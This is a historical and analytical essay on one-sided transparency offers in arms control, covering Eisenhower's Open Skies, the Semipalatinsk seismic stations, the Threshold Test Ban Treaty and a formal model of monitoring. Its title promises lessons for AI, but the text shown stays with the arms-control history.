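# One-sided transparency offers in arms control, how rivals received them, and what they suggest for AI

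## What a one-sided transparency offer is

In a one-sided transparency offer, a government opens a test site, a ship or a missile to a rival before the rival has agreed to do the same. Two hostile states may both prefer fewer weapons, but neither will give up much on the other's word, so most arms control agreements since the 1950s have included some means of checking. Governments usually settle the checking as part of the bargain and only occasionally offer it first. Rivals have dismissed some of these offers as propaganda and have answered others, sometimes years later, with inspections on both sides. Companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar difficulty in convincing competitors that they are holding back.

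*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines transparency as openness of information, and verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. Verification therefore requires an agreement. A state that opens a test site on its own initiative gives its rival transparency, but reciprocal verification, in which each side checks the other's conduct by agreed methods, cannot begin until the two have settled what counts as compliance.

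A one-sided transparency offer is easily confused with a proposal for mutual inspection, in which each side opens up only if the other does. Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The plan, known as Open Skies, would have let Soviet crews take whatever pictures they chose and carry them home to study, but only if the Soviet Union provided "exactly the same facilities for us". Moscow refused, and each country remained as open or closed as before.

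In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group, run seismometers around the nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The United States government had promised nothing in return. A rough test for telling this kind of gesture from a proposal like Open Skies is whether anyone on the rival's side can see something new even if the rival government says no. The Semipalatinsk arrangement gave Americans recordings from inside the Soviet Union, while Open Skies gave the Soviet side nothing new to see after its government refused.

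A one-sided arms cut differs from a transparency offer because it changes what a state owns and may leave its rival no better informed. President George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 without admitting Soviet inspectors. A moratorium, a declared halt that the state can end at will, is similar. The rival may be able to confirm the halt with its own instruments, but the state has shown it nothing new.

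Some promises can't be checked. When President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union had no good way to confirm that he meant it, because a laboratory that has stopped making such weapons looks much the same from outside as one that is still making them.

### Checking from outside and from inside

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars, seismometers and listening equipment, which work from outside the rival's borders and need no permission. On-site inspection puts people or instruments inside the rival's country, though definitions vary slightly. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, uses the term for team visits, manned posts and unattended sensors. UNIDIR uses it only for visits of limited duration and calls the longer-lasting kind on-site monitoring.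 A seismometer left running in Kazakhstan counts as on-site inspection under the broader definition.

The Congressional Research Service points out that a state would run its satellites with or without a treaty, because they supply ordinary intelligence, while inspections take place only under a treaty. The Semipalatinsk stations are interesting largely because they were an exception, operating without a treaty.

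Governments have preferred to leave the outside methods vague. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that the US–Soviet treaties protecting "national technical means" never defined the term. Neither side pressed for a definition, in the American case partly because the United States was reluctant to discuss the more sensitive systems with the Soviets at all.

In 1955 neither country had a reconnaissance satellite, and the United States could learn far less about the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union could learn about it. The Soviet state controlled travel, maps and the press, while a Soviet diplomat in Washington could follow the US defence budget in the newspapers. American officials worried most about surprise attack. In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Eisenhower a 190-page study of that danger.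 According to MIT AeroAstro's summary, the panel thought the United States held a clear offensive advantage that year but was too vulnerable to surprise attack. Boulden (1990), in the history *Open Skies*, lists piercing Soviet secrecy among the proposal's aims, along with testing whether Moscow was serious about disarmament.

### Underground tests and the 150-kiloton limit

Several of the later cases involve nuclear tests, which were harder to monitor when they were held underground. An explosion in the atmosphere throws up radioactive debris that other states can collect outside the tester's borders. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, therefore did not need inspectors. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*, the treaty has no international verification, and each party may use its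 national technical means. Underground tests stayed legal, largely because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections a ban would need.

Observers abroad detect an underground explosion mainly by its seismic waves, which they have to pick out from the constant tremor caused by wind, surf and traffic. They must then decide whether the waves came from an explosion, an earthquake or a quarry blast. If a treaty limits the size of tests, they must also estimate the yield, the explosion's energy measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT).

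By the 1980s, detecting small explosions was not especially difficult. In July 1985, seismometers in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site 3,800 kilometres away, and the signal was well above the noise. Identifying a small explosion was harder, especially if the tester wanted to hide it. Setting off the device in a large enough cavity could weaken the low-frequency signal by a factor of about 70. Seismologists thought this was impractical above 10 kilotons, but they worried about smaller tests, which stations inside the Soviet Union would have helped to identify.

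Measuring yield raised a separate problem, which mattered at any size. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general form of the equation that links a seismic magnitude to a yield:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the measured magnitude and q the yield in kilotons. Seismologists fit the constants A and B to past explosions of known yield, and the bias correction allows for the rock beneath a particular test site. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs seismic energy, while the colder rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well, so a Soviet explosion looks larger from a distance than an American one of the same yield. Because the yield enters through its logarithm, a modest error in the correction multiplies the estimate. American scientists had seen this at home. In 1965 a test in Alaska with a yield of 80 kilotons came out at 300 when they applied the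 Nevada formula. (Paine worked for the NRDC, the group behind the Semipalatinsk stations, which is a reason to read the pair's political judgements with some care. The seismology is standard.)

This was the technical setting of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974. The treaty limits underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100, but the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Seismology had little to do with the choice, since stations outside the testing country could readily have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least.

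The treaty also required each side to test only at designated sites and to announce its tests in advance. Because nobody can predict a yield exactly, the two governments allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. On ratification they would exchange technical data, including the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct testing area, so that each could calibrate its formula for the other's rock.

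Ratification took until 1990. Both governments said they were keeping to the limit from 1976 onwards, but they did not exchange the data until June 1988. Senators hesitated partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough, yet the data that would have improved the measurements was held up waiting for the Senate. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association. By then it had a new verification protocol, which includes seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

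### The cases and how rivals answered

Rivals have answered these offers in four ways. Refusal is an explicit no. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, gave Eisenhower one at the Geneva buffet, and Bohlen (1955) recorded it as "100 percent negative" in the American record, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Silence means the rival lets the offer lapse without a formal answer. In a matching step, the rival does something comparable on its own authority and can undo it the same way. Agreed verification goes further, because both sides accept negotiated methods of checking and give up the freedom to end the checks whenever they like.

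A rival's answer to a transparency offer can change. Moscow refused Open Skies in 1955 and, as Boulden recounts, accepted a revived version in principle in September 1989. It would be rash to credit the original offer with an acceptance that came 34 years later.

Ten gestures between 1955 and 2025 are relevant, but only three (1986, July 1989 and 2019) put access first. The other seven are proposals, pauses, cuts and pledges, which are useful mainly for comparison.

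| Date | What one side offered or did | Who could check it | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Eisenhower proposed Open Skies | Both sides, but only after Soviet acceptance | Refusal |
| 1963 | President John F. Kennedy pledged no atmospheric tests as long as other states held off | Any state able to sample the air for debris | Matching step, then the Partial Test Ban Treaty within two months |
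| 1969 | Nixon renounced biological weapons | Nobody outside the United States, with any confidence | Matching pledge in the convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |
| 1985–87 | The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted nuclear tests | The United States, with seismometers abroad | Refusal to join; American tests went on |
| 1986 | The Soviet Academy of Sciences admitted American seismologists near Semipalatinsk | NRDC scientists, with instruments in Kazakhstan | No matching step from Washington at first; agreed verification of tests by 1990 |
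| May 1989 | Bush revived Open Skies, now for both alliances | All participants, but only after acceptance | Acceptance in principle, then agreed verification in a treaty of 1992 |
| July 1989 | The Soviet government let American physicists take radiation readings from a warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava* | NRDC physicists, with a gamma-ray detector | Refusal: Washington opposed the exercise and did not open its own ships |
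| 1991 | Bush withdrew short-range nuclear weapons | Each side's satellites, in part | Matching step: Gorbachev announced similar cuts and a one-year test halt |
| 2019 | Russia displayed the launch canister of its 9M729 missile, which Washington said broke a treaty | Invited officers and journalists, by eye only | Refusal: American officials stayed away and the United States left the treaty |
| 2025 | President Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits of New START for a year after it expired, if Washington did too | Each side's satellites; inspections had stopped | Silence: no formal reply before the treaty lapsed in February 2026 |

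Some of these entries are debatable. The 1963 treaty soon followed Kennedy's pledge, but it contains no agreed method of checking, so it is closer to a matching step than to agreed verification. The entries for 1986 and July 1989 are not independent, because Thomas Cochran of the NRDC and the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov led both projects, according to Columbia University's biographical note on Cochran. The two projects were received differently. The 2025 offer came from Russia, which had suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* starts from Russia's opposition to intrusive inspections and proposes verifying a future agreement by remote sensing alone.

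There are four competing explanations for this uneven record. The first is that such offers are propaganda, made in the expectation of a refusal. Khrushchev took that view of Open Skies, by Eisenhower's account in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The second is that a secretive state loses more from openness than an open one does, and that access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose military weaknesses, a problem that scholars call the transparency–security trade-off. The third, more hopeful explanation is that a rival responds to a first step when it is a costly signal, an act that a sender with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. The fourth is that the response depends on the receiver's politics. Van der Vink and Paine, for example, trace American resistance to further test limits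 to successive administrations' unwillingness to consider giving up new warhead designs.

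## The view that such offers are propaganda, and Eisenhower's Open Skies

A government can make an offer of openness mainly to influence voters, allies and neutral states rather than its rival. These audiences tend to judge the offer by whether it sounds fair. If it does and the rival refuses, the rival looks like the obstacle to peace, and the government that made the offer has given nothing away. According to the propaganda view, governments often choose their terms to produce this result, and rivals who dismiss the offers have understood them correctly. Open Skies fits this view better than a true one-sided offer would, because its terms were mutual and the United States would give up nothing if the Soviet Union refused.

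Washington had also tried a bluff of this kind three years earlier. In 1952 it proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and China each keep no more than 1 to 1.5 million people under arms. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956), American officials were sure that the communist governments would refuse, so they could take credit for supporting disarmament without any risk of having to disarm. In May 1955 the Soviet government accepted the figure. To comply, the United States would have had to give up or thin out its overseas bases, and it "placed a reservation" on its earlier positions, in effect shelving them. The magazine represented supporters of the US Air Force and had little reason to embarrass Washington, which makes its account somewhat more credible.

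The historian Marc Trachtenberg makes the broader case in *U.S. Arms Control Policy under Eisenhower*, an appendix to a longer work. In his reading, Eisenhower's defence policy assumed that the United States might have to strike first with nuclear weapons, effectively enough that the Soviet Union could not reply in kind. That required a large and lasting lead. Soviet leaders would never sign an agreement that kept them permanently behind, so no serious agreement was possible, and American officials generally knew it. They kept making proposals to avoid offending world opinion. Dulles, the Secretary of State, regarded the whole effort as essentially public relations.

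On Open Skies, Trachtenberg quotes Eisenhower as wanting to propose something "that we can do in our own advantage". Trachtenberg also cites General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force and said he could mount a surprise attack on the Soviet Union no matter how many overflights there were. If LeMay was right, the plan would have done little to prevent surprise attacks, which was its stated purpose.

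Some of this evidence may date from after the proposal. Trachtenberg's footnote on Eisenhower's remarks gathers conversations from 1955 to 1960, and a president might describe an old proposal more coldly after five years of failed talks. Trachtenberg also recommends a 1987 dissertation by Charles Appleby as the best study of the subject, though he notes that Appleby takes Eisenhower's policy much more seriously than he does.

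### From Quantico to Geneva

In June 1955 a panel of advisers met at Quantico, Virginia, to look for Soviet weak points that American policy could exploit. The economist Walt Rostow chaired the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel and reported to Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower. The State Department's editors, in a note to *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* (1955), trace Open Skies to this panel, which called for "free overflights of aircraft" and a mutual inspection of military installations. Lieutenant Colonel P. J. Corso, an army officer, complained in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel* (1955) that unrealistic proposals cancelled out most of the good points in the panel's work.

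Rockefeller then prepared a booklet of advice for the president, "Psychological Strategy at Geneva", dated 11 July. Dulles leafed through it the next day and was annoyed. In *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), Dulles noted that many of the proposals departed from State Department policy. He also recorded telling Rockefeller that they would be competing if the president took advice from both of them on the whole range of foreign affairs. Rockefeller offered to resign if there was no real job for him to do. Dulles seems to have been defending the State Department's authority at least as much as objecting to the booklet's contents.

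Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, gave a different account of where the idea came from. In the Eisenhower Library interview *Mr. Harold Stassen* (1977), he said that Open Skies came directly out of his own group's secret studies and that everybody started claiming credit once it had made a stir. The dates give him some support, since his first full report, which reached Eisenhower on 26 May, already recommended aerial photography as part of any inspection system. But the idea was older than either group. American negotiators had repeatedly proposed aerial inspection to the Soviet Union since 1945 as a way of checking arms cuts. Unlike those proposals, Eisenhower's was meant to guard against surprise attack and came with enormous publicity.

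The competing claims are relevant to the motive for Open Skies. Stassen's staff were working on how to inspect weapons, Rockefeller's were working on how to put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage, and both groups supported the plan.

Dulles kept Stassen and Rockefeller out of the delegation to the Geneva summit. According to Stassen, this was because their presence would have suggested a readiness to talk about disarmament. They waited in Paris. On 19 July they and several colleagues, including Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent Eisenhower a telegram recommending the plan, and Eisenhower called them to Geneva.

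The next morning Eisenhower had breakfast with the British delegation. Harold Macmillan, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviet slogan "Ban the Bomb" would make considerable headway with world opinion. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Breakfast* (1955), the group agreed to answer it by pointing out how weak the Soviet inspection proposals were.

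Later that day Dulles drafted a top-secret message to Washington, the *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955), which is the best single piece of evidence for the propaganda view. He expected the proposal to have a "spectacular appearance" and perhaps to take away the advantage the Soviet Union gained from "ban the bomb". Eisenhower would present the idea as spontaneous, and officials in Washington were to give no hint that it was planned, even though the State Department, the Pentagon and Stassen had all been studying this type of inspection for some time.

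Dulles had an ordinary diplomatic reason for the secrecy. The British and French had not heard about the plan, and he thought they would resent learning that the Americans had arranged it without telling them. Dulles also reported that the military advisers agreed the United States would gain more information than the Soviet Union, and that Radford was enthusiastic. An official planning only a stunt would not have needed to work out who would benefit if the Soviets accepted.

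### The speech and the buffet

Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, chaired the afternoon session on 21 July and opened the discussion of disarmament with Soviet proposals. Eisenhower spoke next. Stassen remembered that Dulles had wanted to save Open Skies for a second speech, as a rejoinder, but that Eisenhower decided on the spot to use it in his first. Dulles had written in his telegram that Eisenhower would raise aerial photography only if he spoke a second time, which supports Stassen's account.

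Much of the speech was about the limits of inspection. Eisenhower admitted that the United States knew of no way to be certain that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, or to establish what it really spent on arms. He thought many earlier disarmament proposals had gone further than anyone could check. Then, addressing the Soviet delegates in particular, he proposed that the two countries exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. He also asked the UN Disarmament Subcommittee, made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, to give priority to studying inspection. He said the United States would reduce its arms once an inspection system had been shown to work, but he gave no figures or date for the reductions.

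Eisenhower was fairly open about addressing a wider audience. He told the conference he had been searching for something that could persuade everyone of American sincerity, and he said the exchange would help "to convince the world" that the two countries were guarding against surprise attack.

Three American accounts of the conversation at the buffet afterwards date from that same month, and they differ on what Nikita Khrushchev objected to. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, took part in the conversation. In the memorandum he drafted, Khrushchev is polite and says he is convinced the president is sincere, but complains that the plan would merely let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, while armaments stayed at their present level or even grew. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, said that as a military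 man he agreed. Eisenhower suggested that Zhukov would have paid a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy. The two Soviet leaders replied that this was true in wartime.

In another *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955), sent the same day, Dulles also reported that the Soviet leaders described the plan as an extension of both sides' intelligence work and no substitute for banning atomic weapons and cutting arms. Neither Bohlen nor Dulles mentions propaganda.

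A week later, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that Khrushchev had called the proposal impractical and "primarily a propaganda move", according to the U.S. Department of State minutes. The day after calling it that, Khrushchev remarked to a group that there were always people at conferences who made proposals they knew the other side would turn down, just to gain a propaganda advantage. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev answered that of course he had not meant the president.

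The complaint about intelligence is better supported. Two people, one of whom was in the conversation, recorded it at the time, and the State Department's editors describe the version in Eisenhower's memoirs as essentially the same as Bohlen's. Khrushchev may have said both things, since Bohlen's memorandum is only a summary. Eisenhower may also have combined the buffet conversation with the next day's remark, which was about propaganda.

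The propaganda complaint implies that Eisenhower hoped for a refusal, while the intelligence complaint implies that he hoped the Soviets would accept. If Khrushchev mainly worried about intelligence gathering, convincing him that Eisenhower was sincere would not have helped, because a sincere Eisenhower would have sent the aircraft.

Popular histories usually say Khrushchev called Open Skies an "espionage plot". HISTORY.com's *President Eisenhower presents his "Open Skies" plan* (2009) quotes the phrase without a source. It comes from Eisenhower's memoir *Mandate for Change* (1963), in which Khrushchev calls the idea a "bald espionage plot" against the Soviet Union. None of the three accounts from July 1955 contains the phrase. It fits the complaint that Bohlen and Dulles recorded, but is much harsher than anything in Bohlen's memorandum, and Eisenhower published it eight years after the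 conversation.

Newspapers were as divided over Eisenhower's motive as historians have been since. James Reston of the *New York Times*, quoted in Time's press round-up *Ike's Proposal* (1955), wrote that Eisenhower had joined the "propaganda parade" with a plan that other Western delegates gave no chance of acceptance. The *Chicago Tribune* thought Eisenhower had made the proposal in order to have it rejected, and was therefore being insincere himself in trying to prove the Soviets insincere. London's *News Chronicle* said that it might have suspected a manoeuvre from anybody else, but that everyone present could tell the president meant it. London's *Daily Telegraph* and the *Hindustan Standard* of New Delhi both complained that the plan did little or nothing for disarmament, which was close to Khrushchev's objection.

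### The Soviet plan of 10 May 1955 and the year of letters

Khrushchev already had an alternative, a disarmament plan that the Soviet Union had presented to the UN subcommittee in London on 10 May, ten weeks before Eisenhower's speech. The plan accepted the Western ceilings on military manpower, including 650,000 each for Britain and France. It would have banned nuclear weapons in stages and stopped nuclear tests as one of the first measures. The Soviet government conceded that a determined state could still make nuclear weapons in secret despite any international controls. To guard against surprise attack, it proposed control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where inspectors would see an army preparing for war.

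Aircraft or missiles could strike before any army mobilised, which was the weakness of the control posts. Air & Space Forces Magazine added that the Soviets never made clear whether the posts could move or what instruments they would have. Eisenhower told Khrushchev that the scheme would need too many inspectors. When Khrushchev replied that it would reveal any forward movement of forces, Eisenhower concluded that the Soviet leaders were still preoccupied with land war.

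Eisenhower was nevertheless willing to accept the posts. He told the National Security Council that Khrushchev had asked him at the buffet to adopt the Soviet inspection plan, and that he had said he would if the Soviet side adopted his. Khrushchev, by his account, made no reply and "ran out". Eisenhower repeated the offer that October in a *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (1955), writing that if inspection teams at key points would help to create a better spirit, "we could accept that too". This would have put Soviet inspectors at American ports and railway junctions. The offer did not cover the manpower ceilings or the ban on nuclear weapons, and Khrushchev's complaints at the buffet suggest that the Soviet side cared more about those.

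The public Soviet refusal was mild at first and hardened over the following year. On 4 August Bulganin told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that aerial photography would achieve little, because two such vast countries could hide anything. He also objected that the plan left out forces and bases in other countries. These objections are hard to reconcile, since someone who thinks photography would achieve little has no reason to want more of it. The United States responded to the objection about bases by extending the plan to cover them.

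Bulganin's letter to Eisenhower of 19 September was courteous, judging by the summary in Eisenhower's eventual reply, the *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (1956) of 1 March. Bulganin agreed that both countries needed safeguards against surprise attack and credited the president with a sincere desire to solve the problem of inspection. But he doubted that the plan would lead to any reduction in arms, and he wanted to include other countries. Eisenhower had a heart attack on 24 September and at first sent only the short October letter. In March he also proposed that, if air and ground inspection worked satisfactorily, the United States would agree that nobody should use newly produced nuclear material to enlarge weapons stockpiles. Trachtenberg counts this proposal as one-sided too, because it would have locked in the American lead.

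In November 1955 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that his government would consider aerial photography favourably, but only in the final stage of disarmament, when states would eliminate their nuclear weapons. Neither the Soviet nor the US government expected to reach that stage. On 16 December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7, against Soviet opposition, for a resolution co-sponsored by the United States. The resolution gave priority to both Eisenhower's plan and Bulganin's control posts, and to any disarmament that was already feasible with safeguards.

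The lopsided vote makes the result look like a bigger American victory than it was. The clause on disarmament expressed the main complaint against Open Skies, that Washington would not say what would follow inspection. It could not, because the Pentagon, the State Department and Stassen's office had not agreed. Britain and France were uneasy for the same reason, since their voters wanted actual reductions. Stassen had talked about Open Skies so much in the subcommittee that Air & Space Forces Magazine compared him to a broken record. According to the magazine, the United States was at times under as much moral pressure as the Soviet Union during the UN debate.

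Bulganin softened the Soviet position slightly in his letter of 1 February 1956. He still declined to enter an aerial inspection system, but he dropped Molotov's reference to the final stage and wrote that appropriate control by mutually agreed methods would be justified. In March the Soviet delegation offered to consider aerial photography at an unspecified stage, once states trusted each other more. By the summer Andrei Gromyko was telling the UN that the "notorious" flights had nothing to do with disarmament. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American delegate, then gave up the demand that inspection come first and hinted that a trial over a small part of each country would be enough to start. Gromyko did not respond directly.

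In November 1956 the Soviet government said it would consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO and Warsaw Pact forces. To the east, this area would have ended close to the Soviet border. In his reply, *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin*, Eisenhower promised to study the idea. The American plan for flights over all of both countries went no further.

### Testing the offer's sincerity

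A government can expect a rival to refuse its offer without wanting a refusal, so a fair test of sincerity is whether it would have gone through with the offer if the rival had accepted. The 1952 manpower proposal failed that test in 1955, when the Soviet Union accepted it and the United States backed away. Open Skies was never tested this way, so the evidence about its sincerity is indirect.

The most damaging evidence is a remark by Eisenhower himself, according to HISTORY.com. The site says he later admitted knowing that Moscow would never accept, but thought a refusal would make the Soviet Union look like the main obstacle to an agreement. It gives no source for this either. The remark is plausible because it matches what other officials were saying in 1955, but it doesn't establish that Eisenhower hoped for a refusal.

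Eisenhower made use of the Soviet rejection of Open Skies. In October 1956, shortly before the presidential election, his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (1956) listed it among his complaints about Soviet conduct.

The closed National Security Council meeting of 28 July 1955 is evidence against the propaganda view. Dulles urged his colleagues not to follow up the plan "as if it were a propaganda stunt". He wanted to send the Soviet Union a note with further details and refrain from criticising it for at least a month. Stassen said his task force was already drafting such a note. Eisenhower wanted to keep pressing the proposal even if that meant accepting some of the Soviet ideas on inspection. The United States submitted an outline plan to the UN subcommittee on 30 August.

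Dulles's plea is weaker evidence than it seems. A propaganda offer works best if nobody thinks it is propaganda, so a cynical Secretary of State might have given the same advice. At that meeting, the council also asked for a study of the summit's psychological effects, particularly in Eastern Europe. Stassen's task force was still filling in the details of a plan that Eisenhower had proposed to begin "immediately".

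Eisenhower's offer to accept the Soviet control posts is harder to explain as propaganda. He made it at the buffet, with no public audience, and it removed one of Khrushchev's reasons to refuse. A government that wanted a refusal would have had more reason to leave the terms unchanged. Later American changes, on overseas bases and a limited trial, also made the offer easier to accept, although by then the United States was under pressure from its allies.

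The best reason to think the United States would have honoured a Soviet yes is that it stood to gain from one. Eisenhower's military advisers wanted the photographs. A yes in 1955 would have given them a view of Soviet airfields and factories that they could not get any other way, in exchange for pictures of a country where, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, anyone could photograph nearly everything from a hired aeroplane. Acceptance of the manpower ceiling, by contrast, would have deprived the United States of its overseas bases. Eisenhower could expect better intelligence if Khrushchev accepted Open Skies and a better reputation if he refused. He was probably sincere by the test, partly because the bargain favoured his own side.

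### Mixed motives and the receiver

A receiver who detects a propaganda motive has less reason to dismiss an offer than the propaganda view suggests, because the benefit of accepting depends on the terms. Soviet crews photographing American bomber bases in 1956 would have taken the same pictures whether Eisenhower was sincere or was following Rockefeller's advice on psychology. Thirty years later, the seismic stations near Semipalatinsk recorded ground motion even though Soviet officials also planned to use them for propaganda.

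The offering government's motive matters more when the benefit depends on what that government does afterwards, as it did with Eisenhower's promise that arms cuts would follow successful inspection. Soviet leaders had just watched the United States back away from the manpower ceiling, so they had good reason to doubt any promise of later cuts. Their demand to see actual cuts in writing was reasonable, and the French and British governments largely shared it.

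Publicity can also make an offer harder to withdraw. Eisenhower had publicly committed his own prestige to Open Skies, and if the Soviets had accepted, withdrawing it would have been humiliating. The same commitment weakened the American bargaining position. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the United States to a customer who tells the only dealer in town that he must have a certain car, and then complains about the price. In return for accepting Open Skies, the Soviets wanted the manpower ceiling.

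A campaign aimed at world opinion can also end in agreement. In his 1953 Atoms for Peace plan, Eisenhower proposed that countries contribute nuclear material to an international pool for peaceful use. The first Soviet reaction was abusive, but the idea proved popular abroad, and by the Geneva summit the Soviet Union had agreed to join the new agency and contribute 50 kilograms of nuclear material. American officials hoped that publicity would do the same for Open Skies. The magazine attributes the harder Soviet line in late 1955 to Moscow's finding that the plan was less popular than it had feared. If so, world opinion did influence the Soviet answer, and a more persuasive campaign might have brought the two sides closer.

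The magazine could only guess at Soviet thinking, and the Soviet Union could join Atoms for Peace without letting American aircraft photograph its bases. Trachtenberg himself says American officials expected a refusal because the Soviet Union had far more secrets to lose, which made the terms unequal. Eisenhower made the proposal so dramatically at Geneva because he wanted good publicity, but Khrushchev would have had much the same reason to refuse it if it had come in a private letter.

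## The view that openness costs one side more than the other

A government can have good reason to refuse a rival's offer of openness even if it believes the offer is sincere, because the same access may harm one side far more than the other. Sergei Khrushchev explained his father's refusal of Open Skies this way in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. Western governments concluded in 1955 that the Soviet Union must be hiding something very dangerous. According to Sergei, it was hiding how weak its forces were, and his father feared that the West might launch a nuclear strike if it found out.

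At Geneva, Eisenhower gave Nikita Khrushchev a brochure with aerial photographs taken from six miles up. Each showed more detail than the one before, and the last showed a man on a lounge chair reading a newspaper. Khrushchev took the brochure home and praised the technology, but the photographs also convinced him that he must keep American aircraft out of Soviet airspace.

Sergei was 20 in 1955 and wrote his account decades later. His father, Nikita Khrushchev, gave a similar reason in his memoirs, writing that foreign inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). But he was writing about inspections for a test ban, and Sergei helped him record the memoirs, so the passage is not much of an independent check on Sergei's account.

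Better evidence comes from Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, who spent five hours with Khrushchev in July 1962. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told him that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases, so an American plan to inspect the country zone by zone would make it simple to inspect them all. Thompson thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but added that "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness".

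The Soviet weakness was real. One of the first flights by the U-2, an American spy plane, found far fewer Soviet heavy bombers than Washington had expected, according to American Heritage's *But On The Other Hand…*. There is good evidence that Khrushchev feared exposure by the early 1960s, but the evidence that he feared it in 1955 is mostly Sergei's word. Khrushchev's complaint at the buffet about intelligence gathering fits Sergei's account, since Khrushchev would hardly have told Eisenhower that he was short of bombers.

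### The least access and the most

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman develop a general theory of this problem. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could often save money by agreeing to keep the same balance with fewer weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect its weapons, and they ask why states so often refuse.

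Their model has a watcher and a state that might arm. The watcher offers the other state better terms in their disputes if it does not arm, and withdraws them if it detects cheating. The watched state decides whether to admit monitoring, and then whether to arm in secret. It will keep to the deal if cheating puts at least as much at risk as it promises to gain. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

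δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one round, and k is its cost. S is the total value the deal creates for the two sides, compared with no deal. G is what the watched state would gain by becoming armed rather than facing punishment, and δ is the discount factor. New weapons become known at once and end the deal, so a state that tries to arm loses its reward from the deal if the attempt succeeds, or if it fails and the watcher detects it. Better monitoring raises τ, and the lowest τ that satisfies the condition is the least transparency that will assure the watcher.

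Inspectors who come to count missiles also learn where the missiles are, how well they are guarded and what is in the next building. That knowledge would help the inspecting state in a war or an arms race. Beyond some level of access, it would rather use the knowledge than keep the deal. The inspected state expects this and will refuse to allow that much access. If checking compliance requires more than the inspected state will allow, no deal is possible. The two states can make a deal without inspections if spies and satellites already provide enough information.

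Some invented numbers illustrate the point, though they leave out much of the model. Suppose a state would gain 60 by arming undetected and lose 40 if the watcher caught it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 60 percent, because the expected gain (0.4 × 60) then equals the expected loss (0.6 × 40). Suppose also that the watcher could gain 50p by exploiting what it saw, where p is the chance of detection its access provides, but would lose 20 by breaking the deal. The watcher will keep the deal only while 50p is no more than 20, so the watched state can safely allow a detection chance of at most 40 percent. The two cannot agree because the watcher needs at least 60 percent.

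A more open country, with fewer secrets left to lose, might give away only 20p, so it could safely allow complete access. If both countries had to accept 60 percent access, the open one could sign, but the closed one would refuse, however sincere the offer. If better equipment halved what inspectors learned by accident in the closed country, from 50p to 25p, its limit would rise to 80 percent, and any level between 60 and 80 percent would work.

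Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring reveals nothing of military value beyond whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the watched state loses nothing by allowing as much access as the watcher needs. In practice, the harm to the watched state's security depends on what else is near the inspected sites. Inspectors checking a ban on producing nuclear material would visit a few large plants, while those checking a ban on turning it into bombs might have to visit many military bases.

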